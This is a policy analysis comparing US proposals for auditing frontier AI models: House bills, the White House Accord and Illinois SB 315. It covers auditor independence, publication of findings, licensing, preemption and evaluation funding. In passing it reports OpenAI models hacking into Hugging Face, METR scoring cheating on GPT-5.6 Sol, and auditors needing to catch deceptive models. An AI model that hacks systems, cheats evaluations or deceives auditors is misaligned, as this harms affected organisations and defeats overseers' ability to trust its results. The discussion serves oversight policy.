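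The two texts apply to different companies. Both define a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the June draft, a developer of such a model would need an IVO if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In the July text, it would need one if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company with $4 billion in revenue and $20 billion in spending would not need an IVO but would still need the annual compliance audit. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

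An IVO has a harder job than a compliance auditor because it must judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, not just whether the company did what it promised. The bills define the standard as risk mitigation that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For this purpose, a catastrophe kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An IVO would therefore have to weigh the probability and size of benefits that nobody has seen yet against harms that may never happen. Two competent IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

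Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The IVO would be reporting a customer that could replace it. The July text does not cap the share of an IVO's income that may come from one developer, guarantee the length of an engagement or restrict a developer's freedom to change IVOs. The under secretary could address these issues in regulations, but the bill would not require it.

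Several provisions, however, would discourage lenient auditing. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard. The July text adds a defence for an IVO that reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This gives auditors a strong reason to report problems in writing. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, which would be a useful check on a lenient auditor, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it.

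### Independent of the industry, but not of the government

Under the June draft, the director can license an IVO only after finding that it "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". An IVO that lost that independence would lose its licence. The FRONTIER Act repeats the test and also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how independent IVOs are from the industry and what threatens that independence. Neither the test nor the report covers independence from the government.

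An evaluator that earned 80% of its income from Commerce Department contracts could still satisfy the independence test in either text. The IVO would have to report its funding sources to the office, so officials would know about the contracts, but government money is not among the listed grounds for refusing or revoking a licence. The director or under secretary could write broader conflict-of-interest rules, but would then be deciding how much influence their own department may have.

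The government would have considerable influence over an IVO even without paying it. An applicant would have to submit its benchmarks, metrics and methods for approval, and the office would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The office would also have to revoke the licence if new technology later made those methods obsolete. Officials need these powers to keep out incompetent auditors. But whether a test is "adequate" will often be a matter of opinion, so officials could also use the powers to steer auditors away from a method that produced embarrassing results.

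The FRONTIER Act's protection against lawsuits is a less obvious source of influence. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. By law, an IVO could not be guilty of such misconduct if it had followed its legal obligations and the under secretary's regulations, guidelines and "recommendations". Auditors would therefore have a financial reason to follow even informal advice from the government.

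The test also doesn't make clear what counts as independence from the AI industry. On a strict reading, an evaluator that takes fees from developers isn't independent, so every IVO would fail the test once it had a paying client. A looser reading might exclude only firms with ownership ties to a developer. Apollo Research, which takes fees from developers, and METR, which receives free model access, wouldn't know whether they qualified until the licensing rules came out.

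For its annual compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act would bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar payment that depends on the result. Epoch AI, which holds AI stocks as a hedge, could therefore be ineligible to audit any company whose shares it owned. The ban would be easy to apply, but an auditor might still favor the developer in the hope of being hired again the next year.

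H.R. 9363 has no independence test because its evaluator is a government office. It also does not protect that office from companies' influence. The director must consult AI developers before publishing any standard or guideline, but has no matching duty to consult outside evaluators. The House Science Committee's page, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, lists better coordination between government and industry among the bill's aims. Close contact with developers is probably unavoidable because the office relies on their consent, but it makes the lack of conflict-of-interest rules more noticeable.

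### Who publishes the findings

Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". The bill sets no deadline and does not require the director to give reasons for keeping a result private. An administration could lawfully withhold a finding that embarrassed a favoured company, or publish only the evaluations that made foreign models look bad. The Secretary would report to Congress every year on the office's budget and goals, on international competition and on emerging capabilities, but not on the results of individual tests.

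Under the June draft, the director would receive each IVO's full report and publish periodic summaries of the combined findings, redacted to protect trade secrets, national security and public safety. Readers might learn that some developers had weak safeguards, but not which ones. Developers would have to publish their own reports on each new model, including how much they had used third parties to assess it.

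The FRONTIER Act goes furthest towards open publication. An IVO would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not approve it first. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish the report and a summary of its findings. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect listed interests, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, privacy and national security, and would have to describe and justify what it removed. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general considered a redaction too broad, the under secretary would have 30 days to review it.

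These terms are stronger than the ones METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI to approve the post before publication, but the developer would still control publication. The bill gives the IVO no express right to release its own report if the developer publishes late or redacts too much, and the official who settles disputes over redactions serves the administration.

State attorneys general provide some protection against that official. Both texts let them opt in to receive reports from the auditing scheme and bring their own enforcement cases. Trahan's office argues in its FAQ that with several enforcers "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". If a federal official tried to suppress an audit, state officials who had already read it, possibly from the other party, could still act on it. H.R. 9363 contains nothing similar.

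### Which bills would pay outside evaluators

None of the three House texts sets up grants for independent evaluators in its provisions on testing and auditing. H.R. 9363 funds only a public office. That office might hire outside evaluators for particular jobs, as it did with SecureBio in 2025, but the bill reserves no money for them. The June draft also gives its $100 million a year to the office. The office could charge IVOs fees, in which case evaluators would be paying the government.

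The June draft would give evaluators in-kind help but would not pay their staff. Its section on the testing office, the part that overlaps with the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, covers both nonprofit and private evaluators. The office would catalogue existing tests, check whether they work, and hold meetings twice a year to share advice on building evaluations. Small organisations could benefit, particularly from the independent checks on test quality, which none of them can easily afford.

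The FRONTIER Act would create customers for evaluators by requiring the largest developers to buy assessments at least twice a year. The immunity from lawsuits would also spare IVOs a risk that might otherwise be hard to insure. These provisions would benefit organisations that want to sell audits, but an evaluator that refuses developers' money, as METR does, would gain little unless it changed its policy or found someone else to pay.

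The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would also build up a public regulator, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. A federal subsidy for independent evaluators would therefore need terms that the House texts lack, starting with who awards the money, how long a grant lasts and whether the recipient may publish without the agency's approval.

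## Arguments for and against a statute

Legal status and public funding are separate questions. The Commerce Department has run its testing office since November 2023 without a law establishing it, and Illinois has passed a law that requires audits but doesn't fund them. Advocates of a federal statute have to show what it would add that funding, goodwill or an executive order could not.

Supporters of a statute argue that officials can rename, redirect or close an office that other officials created, and that only a law can force a developer to open its models to testers. They add that Congress and the courts can enforce written duties, and that common standards stop developers from hiring the most lenient evaluator. A voluntary accord and a state law both provide for outside audits without a federal statute, so they could be used to test these claims.

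### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive their reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

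The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before its client has decided what those controls must achieve.

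The clause on auditors, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" that will assess whether the controls work as intended. The clause doesn't define "independent", so a company could hire a firm that gets most of its income from that company and still claim to have met the commitment. And because the company designs the controls, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as intended. The findings go to the company's board, and none of the four commitments mentions publishing them.

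Seven companies made a similar promise to the White House in 2023. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Accord does set a deadline for hiring an auditor, three months after signing, but a company that misses it breaks no law.

### Illinois's audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the law builds on laws in California and New York to create a state-driven national standard. California and New York require developers to publish safety information but not to undergo audits, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026).

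From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the law's main safety section. Much of that section concerns whether the company has published a safety framework and followed it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor needs some technical judgement to assess whether the company's public claims are accurate.

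The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, is much more specific about independence than the Accord. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may forbid it to take notes or copy documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to state officials.

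The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit provisions do not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client or stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a harsh report. They also include nothing about independence from government. Illinois auditors would probably have more of that independence than federally licensed ones, though, because the state does not license them, approve their methods or fund them.

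The table compares the two arrangements with the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Independence from developers | Promised but not defined | No financial interest either way; fee cannot depend on the result | IVO must show independence from the AI industry |
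| Independence from government | No rule | No rule, but no state licence either | No rule, and a federal office issues licences |
| Right of access | None | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Publication | Not among the commitments | Redacted report within 30 days | Redacted report within 30 days |

### Would a statute make the testing office last?

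The clearest argument for establishing the federal testing office by statute is that its existence currently depends on the administration. On his third day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI and told officials to review everything the government had done under it. Two months later, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) warned that the office was only temporary and urged Congress to authorise it permanently. The office has survived, but its name has changed twice since then.

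*Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), from the fiscally conservative National Taxpayers Union Foundation, makes a related argument. It calls White House coordination of AI policy "inherently fragile" because the science office responsible has a small budget, no regulatory authority of its own and little protection from changes in leadership. The foundation wants Congress to build evaluation into a renewed National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act instead.

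A short sunset clause would undo much of this benefit. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized the testing office for three years, roughly as long as it has already lasted without a statute. Even a permanent law would protect the office's existence more than its judgement, because the House bills would still let the Commerce Secretary replace the director.

The argument that a statute would make the office more permanent still holds if the law is long-lasting. A Secretary who can now close or repurpose the office by order would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law or openly disregard it. An administration could still run the office badly, but getting rid of the office would be slower and more public.

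### Can only a law compel access?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. The episode made it less clear whether executive action can compel a developer to act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an article by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, treats it as the best evidence for a statute because the government was apparently caught by surprise, used powers not designed for AI models, and gave the company no due process. Bullock expects officials to keep handling serious risks this way, one case at a time, unless Congress passes new legislation.

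The order shows that the government can already stop a model, which gives companies a strong reason to cooperate when officials ask to test one. Neither this power nor the leverage it creates gives outside evaluators anything they can use. Gillian Hadfield, who developed the IVO idea with colleagues at the nonprofit Fathom, describes the dispute over the order in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Anthropic denied that the technique behind the order was dangerous and complained that it had seen almost none of the government's evidence. Hadfield argues that no neutral body could settle the matter.

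An evaluator with a legal right of access could have examined the model without relying on the goodwill of either side. It could also return after reporting unfavorable findings, when a developer is least likely to invite it back. This is the strongest part of the argument for access. It supports a statute, but not necessarily a federal one, because Illinois has created such a right for its auditors.

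A federal statute would not necessarily make testing mandatory. Brookings wants the testing office established in law but would keep testing voluntary, as would H.R. 9363. Brookings compares the office's work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's tests of facial recognition software, which developers submit voluntarily and the institute ranks for accuracy. That arrangement suits companies that want a good ranking to show buyers. It is less likely to work for a developer that expects an embarrassing result about biological weapons, so a voluntary statute would have to be justified by its other benefits.

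### Duties on paper and in practice

The National Taxpayers Union Foundation argues that federal evaluation capacity is growing faster than the rules that govern it. It wants a statute that defines the purpose of the evaluations, keeps research and assessment separate from enforcement, and sets minimum rules for transparency and for correcting mistakes. Developers could then challenge evaluations of their models that they believed were wrong. If Congress opened the correction process beyond the developers, outside researchers could also challenge results they thought were too generous.

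How much a statute would achieve depends on its wording. Courts can order an agency to do something specific that a law requires, but they seldom interfere with choices the law leaves to officials. A court could enforce a duty to publish every evaluation within 60 days, but H.R. 9363 provides only that the director "may" publish, so a court would have little basis for ordering publication.

Regulators can also leave clear powers unused. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to police the auditors of listed companies. According to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence in government, the board brought only 18 enforcement cases between 2003 and 2019, although it had identified 808 seriously defective audits by the four largest accounting firms. Some of those defects may not have warranted a case, but that probably doesn't explain such a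 wide gap.

Bullock sees the same risk for AI. The June draft's results would depend on the Commerce Department, and he notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. He would still create the powers now, so that they exist if political will appears later. But an administration that wanted to protect a favoured company could also use them. An office that licenses every auditor in the country can put pressure on all of them by changing a single rule or delaying licence renewals. Illinois avoids that danger because it has no such office, but it also has nobody to disqualify an incompetent auditor.

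Giving state attorneys general a role, as the June draft does, would reduce the risk more reliably than relying on a well-meaning Secretary. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* praises the draft for letting them ask a court to stop a dangerous model without giving the government a unilateral veto. Bullock is less sure the enforcement provisions would work. He writes that the federal office could clearly punish a developer for not hiring an auditor, but that the draft might not require the developer to act meaningfully on the auditor's recommendations.

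### Lenient auditors and immature standards

A developer that may hire any auditor has an incentive to find a lenient one. Bullock expects this to happen in Illinois, with auditors competing to cause their customers the least trouble. The state law calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it does not explicitly authorise any official to write them. A federal office could set minimum requirements, reject auditors with conflicts of interest and revoke licences.

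Bullock also cites California as an example of what happens without a minimum standard. The state requires developers to publish a safety framework but has no realistic way to demand a good one, and he describes xAI's as "barebones". Illinois's requirements for frameworks are substantially the same, so an auditor there could correctly certify that a company had followed its framework even if the framework committed it to very little.

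Fathom proposes separating the company that builds a model, the organisation that tests it and the government body that decides how safe it must be. It criticises OpenAI's policy proposal because developers would hire their own auditors instead of using a government-licensed group with rules on financial independence. The House drafts that Fathom prefers would add the licence, but developers would still choose which licensed organisation tests their models. If five IVOs held licences, a developer could pick the one that usually gave it the benefit of the doubt, which could push the other four to be more lenient to win work.

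Financial auditing has had this problem for decades, despite detailed standards and a federal regulator. The Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting’s Big Lie* objects to calling audit firms independent when the companies they audit choose them, pay them and can fire them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same objection to IVOs and proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. Insurers would have a stronger reason than auditors to be strict, but only up to the limits of their policies, which the catastrophes that concern Congress could easily exceed. Common standards would therefore raise the minimum quality of audits, but developers would still be able to look for a lenient auditor unless a law took the choice away from them.

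A statute requiring audits also needs standards to audit against. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models, and that companies would risk penalties of up to $3 million for failing to do the impossible. NetChoice has an interest in defeating such laws, but its description of the field is hard to dispute. Brookings says the science of assessing trustworthiness is "just beginning". Hadfield agrees that the necessary tests don't exist and that nobody can say when a model has had enough testing to be called safe, but she argues that licensing would attract the investment and talent needed to develop those tests.

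This objection is strongest against a law that requires auditors to certify safety. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating, and a statute that fixed the scoring rule in 2026 could make such measurements worse for years. The objection is much weaker against Illinois's audit, which mostly checks whether a company did what it said it would. It barely applies to rights of access and publication, because an evaluator needs those whatever methods it uses. Congress could put the rights in the statute and leave the methods to regulations, which an agency can revise as the science improves.

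### Would licensing favour large firms?

NetChoice also argues that compliance costs are harder for start-ups to bear than for established companies. This is a weak objection to the Illinois audit, because the duty doesn't apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. At the prices estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a basic audit would cost the smallest covered company at most 0.12% of its revenue. A long delay before a release could cost more than the audit, but the Illinois law doesn't require developers to wait for the auditor before releasing a model.

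The more serious worry is that licensing could favor large accounting firms over small specialist auditors. It requires applications, documented procedures, legal advice and insurance, which a large accounting firm is already equipped to handle and a nonprofit with a few dozen researchers may not be. At a congressional briefing in December 2025, Miles Brundage, who now runs an AI auditing nonprofit, said that the accounting oversight board has about 800 staff, probably more than the whole field of AI assurance (outside testing and auditing of AI systems). Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* records the remark as evidence that the field needs investment, but the comparison also suggests how quickly large accounting firms could outnumber the specialists. The accounting profession is interested in this work, and the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* presents certified public accountants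 as natural evaluators of AI systems.

Illinois's wording makes it easier for large firms to become auditors. An auditor must have experience "employing or contracting with" people who understand frontier model safety. A large firm could meet that condition by subcontracting specialists, while still keeping the client, signing the report and deciding what went into it.

Limited evidence from Europe suggests that stricter rules may reduce the number of auditors. A 2024 European Commission analysis, as summarised by the ECMI, a research institute on capital markets, found that fewer firms were auditing the EU's banks, insurers and listed companies than before the EU tightened its audit rules. Four large firms dominated the market. However, the rules may not have caused the decline, and AI auditing would be starting with a handful of small organisations, whereas accounting already had very large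 firms.

Consolidation might make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, because a firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose a developer's fee, while a small evaluator may not survive the loss. But Arthur Andersen's size did not protect its audits of Enron. Consolidation is more likely to reduce quality, if the organisations that can catch a deceptive model end up working for firms whose expertise is in completing audit files. Congress could reduce that risk by offering licences for narrow specialties, so that an evaluator of biological risks would not have to apply for a licence covering every other area. Fathom itself says that a competitive market fits voluntary verification more naturally than compulsory checks on catastrophic risk, and it leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. A single IVO would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator,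 but it would be an easy target for political pressure.

### What would happen to state law

The most damaging criticism of the Great American AI Act was that it would override state laws on AI development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported in June that the draft had drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but still judged it "net-negative" because it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He expected courts to read that phrase broadly enough to cover laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft would also have blocked new state laws on model development in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable.

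The National Taxpayers Union Foundation supports national standards for AI risk assessment, but it too warns against displacing state rules before Congress has set federal standards to replace them. Preemption could end state rules immediately, while a federal audit duty could take a year or more to begin, and longer if an unwilling administration delayed it.

This is an objection to pre-emption, the overriding of state law, which a federal statute doesn't have to include. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. The Illinois law also offers a solution to developers' main practical complaint, that they might have to pay for two similar audits. Illinois officials must designate federal rules whose audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow those rules counts as complying with Illinois law to the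 extent that it meets them. One audit could therefore satisfy both governments if Congress passed a strong enough audit requirement, but the Illinois audit would still apply if the federal requirement were weak.

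## The case for public money, and the replies

A legal right to test a model doesn't pay for the staff and computing time that a test requires. Supporters of public funding think that neither the market nor donors will cover the cost, and their argument has five steps:

1. Many people benefit from evaluation results without paying for them, so markets produce too few.
2. Developers that pay evaluators can reward lenient ones with more work.
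3. Philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to make up the difference.
4. Government can supply money on a large scale, computing power and classified knowledge.
5. Public funds should therefore fill the gap.

The conclusion could be false even if the premises are true, because a law could instead make developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator.

### What supporters have asked for

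In March 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) suggested support including research money, prizes, data, computing power and help with access to models. The agency also wanted the government to build its own capacity as a backstop. NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) urged Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute, as the federal testing office was then called, and a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. A footnote left open whether fees from companies could cover some of the cost, and cited research on the fees that finance federal meat inspection.

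Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy nonprofit, led a coalition letter to House appropriators that April. Congress had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology $55 million for AI work, including $10 million for the testing office, by then called CAISI, and the coalition wanted more. After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, the group argued more broadly in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* that research on AI reliability is a collective good that companies have too little incentive to fund, and that only the federal government could fund it with enough scale, consistency and diversity. The funding requests in both documents cover public offices and research programmes, but not the running costs of independent evaluators.

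In *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking* (2025), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Jensen and Reynolds ask legislators to fund universities, think tanks and even local community groups that want to test AI models. They also say the testing should be free of government and industry interests. The two demands are compatible, since a government can pay for work without directing it, but Jensen and Reynolds don't rely on the government to stay out. They give the most important role to private foundations, which they want to jointly fund several large benchmarking projects. A follow-up CSIS essay, *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*, asks the Trump administration to set up funding for evaluation and to let universities and think tanks lead the work.

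### Are evaluation results a public good?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and the producer can't shut people out. A published evaluation fits this description because a hospital, a regulator and a rival developer can all read the same report, whoever paid for it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this into a formal model. An AI system's benchmark score *s* depends on its true quality *q*, a systematic bias *ξ* and a random error *ε*:

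*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

*B* is the benchmark's validity, and higher validity means less random error. Raising it takes an investment *I*, which costs *C*(*I*), and a benchmark of validity *B* is worth *V*(*B*) to society. The best investment for society maximises *V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*). A private producer receives only a fraction *α* of the value, so it maximises *αV*(*B*) − *C*(*I*) and invests less.

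Suppose a producer can improve a test in steps that cost $1 million each. In this invented example, the first step is worth $5 million to the public, the second $3 million, the third $1.5 million and the fourth $0.5 million. Society gains from the first three steps because each is worth more than it costs. But a producer that collects a quarter of the value would earn $1.25 million from the first step and only $0.75 million from the second, so it would stop after the first.

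The shortfall follows directly from the model's assumption that *α* is less than one, but the model includes no estimate of *α*. It may be close to one for some tests, since a company that sells a coding assistant needs to know how well it codes and will pay to find out. For other tests it is probably close to zero. Researchers at CSIS built a benchmark of foreign policy crises and found that some models, including DeepSeek V2 and a small version of Llama 3.1, recommended force more often than others did. Few developers would see a commercial reason to pay for that finding. The case for public money is therefore much stronger for tests like this one than for tests of coding ability.

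The case for public money also applies more to findings than to the tests themselves. SecureBio can sell licences for its tests because it can withhold them from anyone who doesn't pay. Esposito and Zhang want evaluators to be open about their procedures but keep their current questions secret, since developers can train models on published questions. Spending public money on reports that only an agency could read would not correct the failure that justified the spending.

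Evaluators would need this money every year. A question can distinguish between two models only if its difficulty is close to what the best models can do, so old questions become useless as AI improves. Esposito and Zhang expect replacements to become more expensive because fewer experts can write them. Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. The premium workers there earned over their usual hourly pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This gives some support to their forecast, but it comes from one platform and doesn't establish how fast costs will rise.

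### Fees and donations

The best evidence that paying customers can corrupt an audit comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher.

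The trial covered 473 plants, according to a summary by 3ie, a development research organisation. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, while independent agencies rechecked a random selection of reports. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much the source of the fee mattered compared with the random assignment or the rechecks. The results also don't show that taxpayers must fund the audits. A pool that polluters paid into could have worked the same way if they had no say over who received the money.

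The claim that philanthropy is too small looks weaker than it did a few years ago. In October 2026 alone, Epoch AI's donors gave it roughly twice what Congress gave the federal testing office for all of fiscal 2026. Epoch does much more than evaluate models, but the comparison suggests that donors can fund work on a similar scale to the government's current effort.

Such large, irregular donations are hard to plan around, though federal budgets also change sharply. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's total funding rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion in a year, after a proposal to cut it. An evaluator would be safest with several funding sources that are unlikely to be cut at the same time. For this reason, Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, proposes a network of research institutes with both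 government and philanthropic funding, and argues that a mix would reduce undue influence.

### What government can supply

Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Evaluators that use free computing power from developers rely on companies they may have to criticise, and a federal grant would let them buy computing power instead.

However, money can't buy access to a model that its developer refuses to share. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that thousands of people are willing to evaluate models but need access and the developers' permission. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise that good-faith testers won't face legal action. A safe harbour would cost taxpayers very little, and it might help researchers who already have salaries and equipment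 more than a grant would.

Classified knowledge is a better argument for employing government testers than for subsidizing outside ones. Officials may know which steps in building a weapon an attacker would find hardest, and a good test might depend on that information. But an outside evaluator that used it would need security clearances and might not be able to publish the result. In that case the government would be paying for information only it could use, which may be worth having but isn't a public good in the economists' sense.

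Outside evaluators have an advantage over the government in hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit testing experts because they can easily earn more in the private sector. A nonprofit with a federal grant could offer salaries above the government's pay scale.

### What the money would buy

Congress gave the federal testing office $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office will eventually need close to $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he proposed that sum in an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the office would need. IFP, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million.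 All these figures are for a public office, but they are a useful guide to what grant programmes of the same size could achieve.

Published prices allow a rough estimate of evaluation costs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, puts the cost of one run of PaperBench, a benchmark that asks an AI agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks. Running every combination eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeated runs matter because agents' results vary. On one benchmark, a success rate of 60% on a single run fell to 25% when success was required on all eight runs.

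These prices leave out most of the staff who design tests and interpret results. Suppose six specialists spend 13 weeks on an evaluation at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for expert work in a cost comparison covered by The Decoder. Their time would cost $468,000. Eight runs of a benchmark as expensive as PaperBench would bring the total to $544,000, within the range *Frontier AI Auditing* gives for a basic audit.

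| What the programme buys | Cost of each | $10 million | $20 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one run of PaperBench | $9,500 | 1,052 | 2,105 | 10,526 |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, eight runs each | $320,000 | 31 | 62 | 312 |
| Staffed evaluation (illustrative) | $544,000 | 18 | 36 | 183 |
| Level 2 audit | $1 million or more | 10 at most | 20 at most | 100 at most |

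The figures in the table are based on all the money being spent on evaluations. If a $20 million programme spent a quarter of its budget on administration and new methods, it could pay for 27 staffed evaluations instead of 36.

At $100 million, the top of the range, the programme would run short of specialists before it ran short of money. Each staffed evaluation takes one and a half years of specialist time, so 183 of them would occupy about 275 people for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that the whole field of dedicated safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time employees. A sudden expansion on this scale would probably raise salaries, or pay for weaker work, before it produced 183 good evaluations. A $20 million programme would need about 54 specialists, which is ambitious but plausible, and Congress could expand it as more people trained.

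Some useful tests cost very little. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees to model providers, and in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) the cheapest benchmark averaged $13 per evaluation. The strongest models, which raise the most serious safety questions, tend to cost the most to test. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on natural hazards, cost about $3,270 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Falling prices may not solve this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even as the price of a given level of performance fell, probably because newer models are larger and reason at greater length.

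### Should developers pay instead?

Critics of a subsidy can reply that companies should pay to check their own products. The companies profit from the models and create the risks, so taxpayer-funded evaluation spares them an ordinary business cost. Kalkar and colleagues accept much of this when they ask how auditors could be financially independent of developers "without being a taxpayer burden".

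Large developers can afford to pay for audits. For a company just large enough to need an IVO under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, with $10 billion of AI spending over three years, audits at $5 million a year would add 0.15% to that spending. A levy could also raise as much as the subsidies under discussion. At a rate of 0.1%, six developers that each spent $3.3 billion a year on AI would provide about $20 million, as much as H.R. 9363 would authorise.

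This reply works for routine audits of commercial models, provided that someone other than the developer chooses the auditor, but it works less well for tests with no obvious client to bill. Anyone can download models from DeepSeek and Qwen, but an American evaluator has no easy way to charge the Chinese developers. No single company has a duty to pay for a comparison of every leading model, or for research into whether a popular benchmark measures anything useful. A levy could fund this work too, but if Congress imposed the levy and an agency spent it, evaluators would be just as exposed to the government as with an ordinary grant.

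### Would mandates or insurers create enough demand?

If the law required audits, evaluators might earn enough from them to do without grants. NTIA made a version of this argument in 2024. It thought the field was too immature for audits of every high-risk system but expected "forcing functions" to help the field mature.

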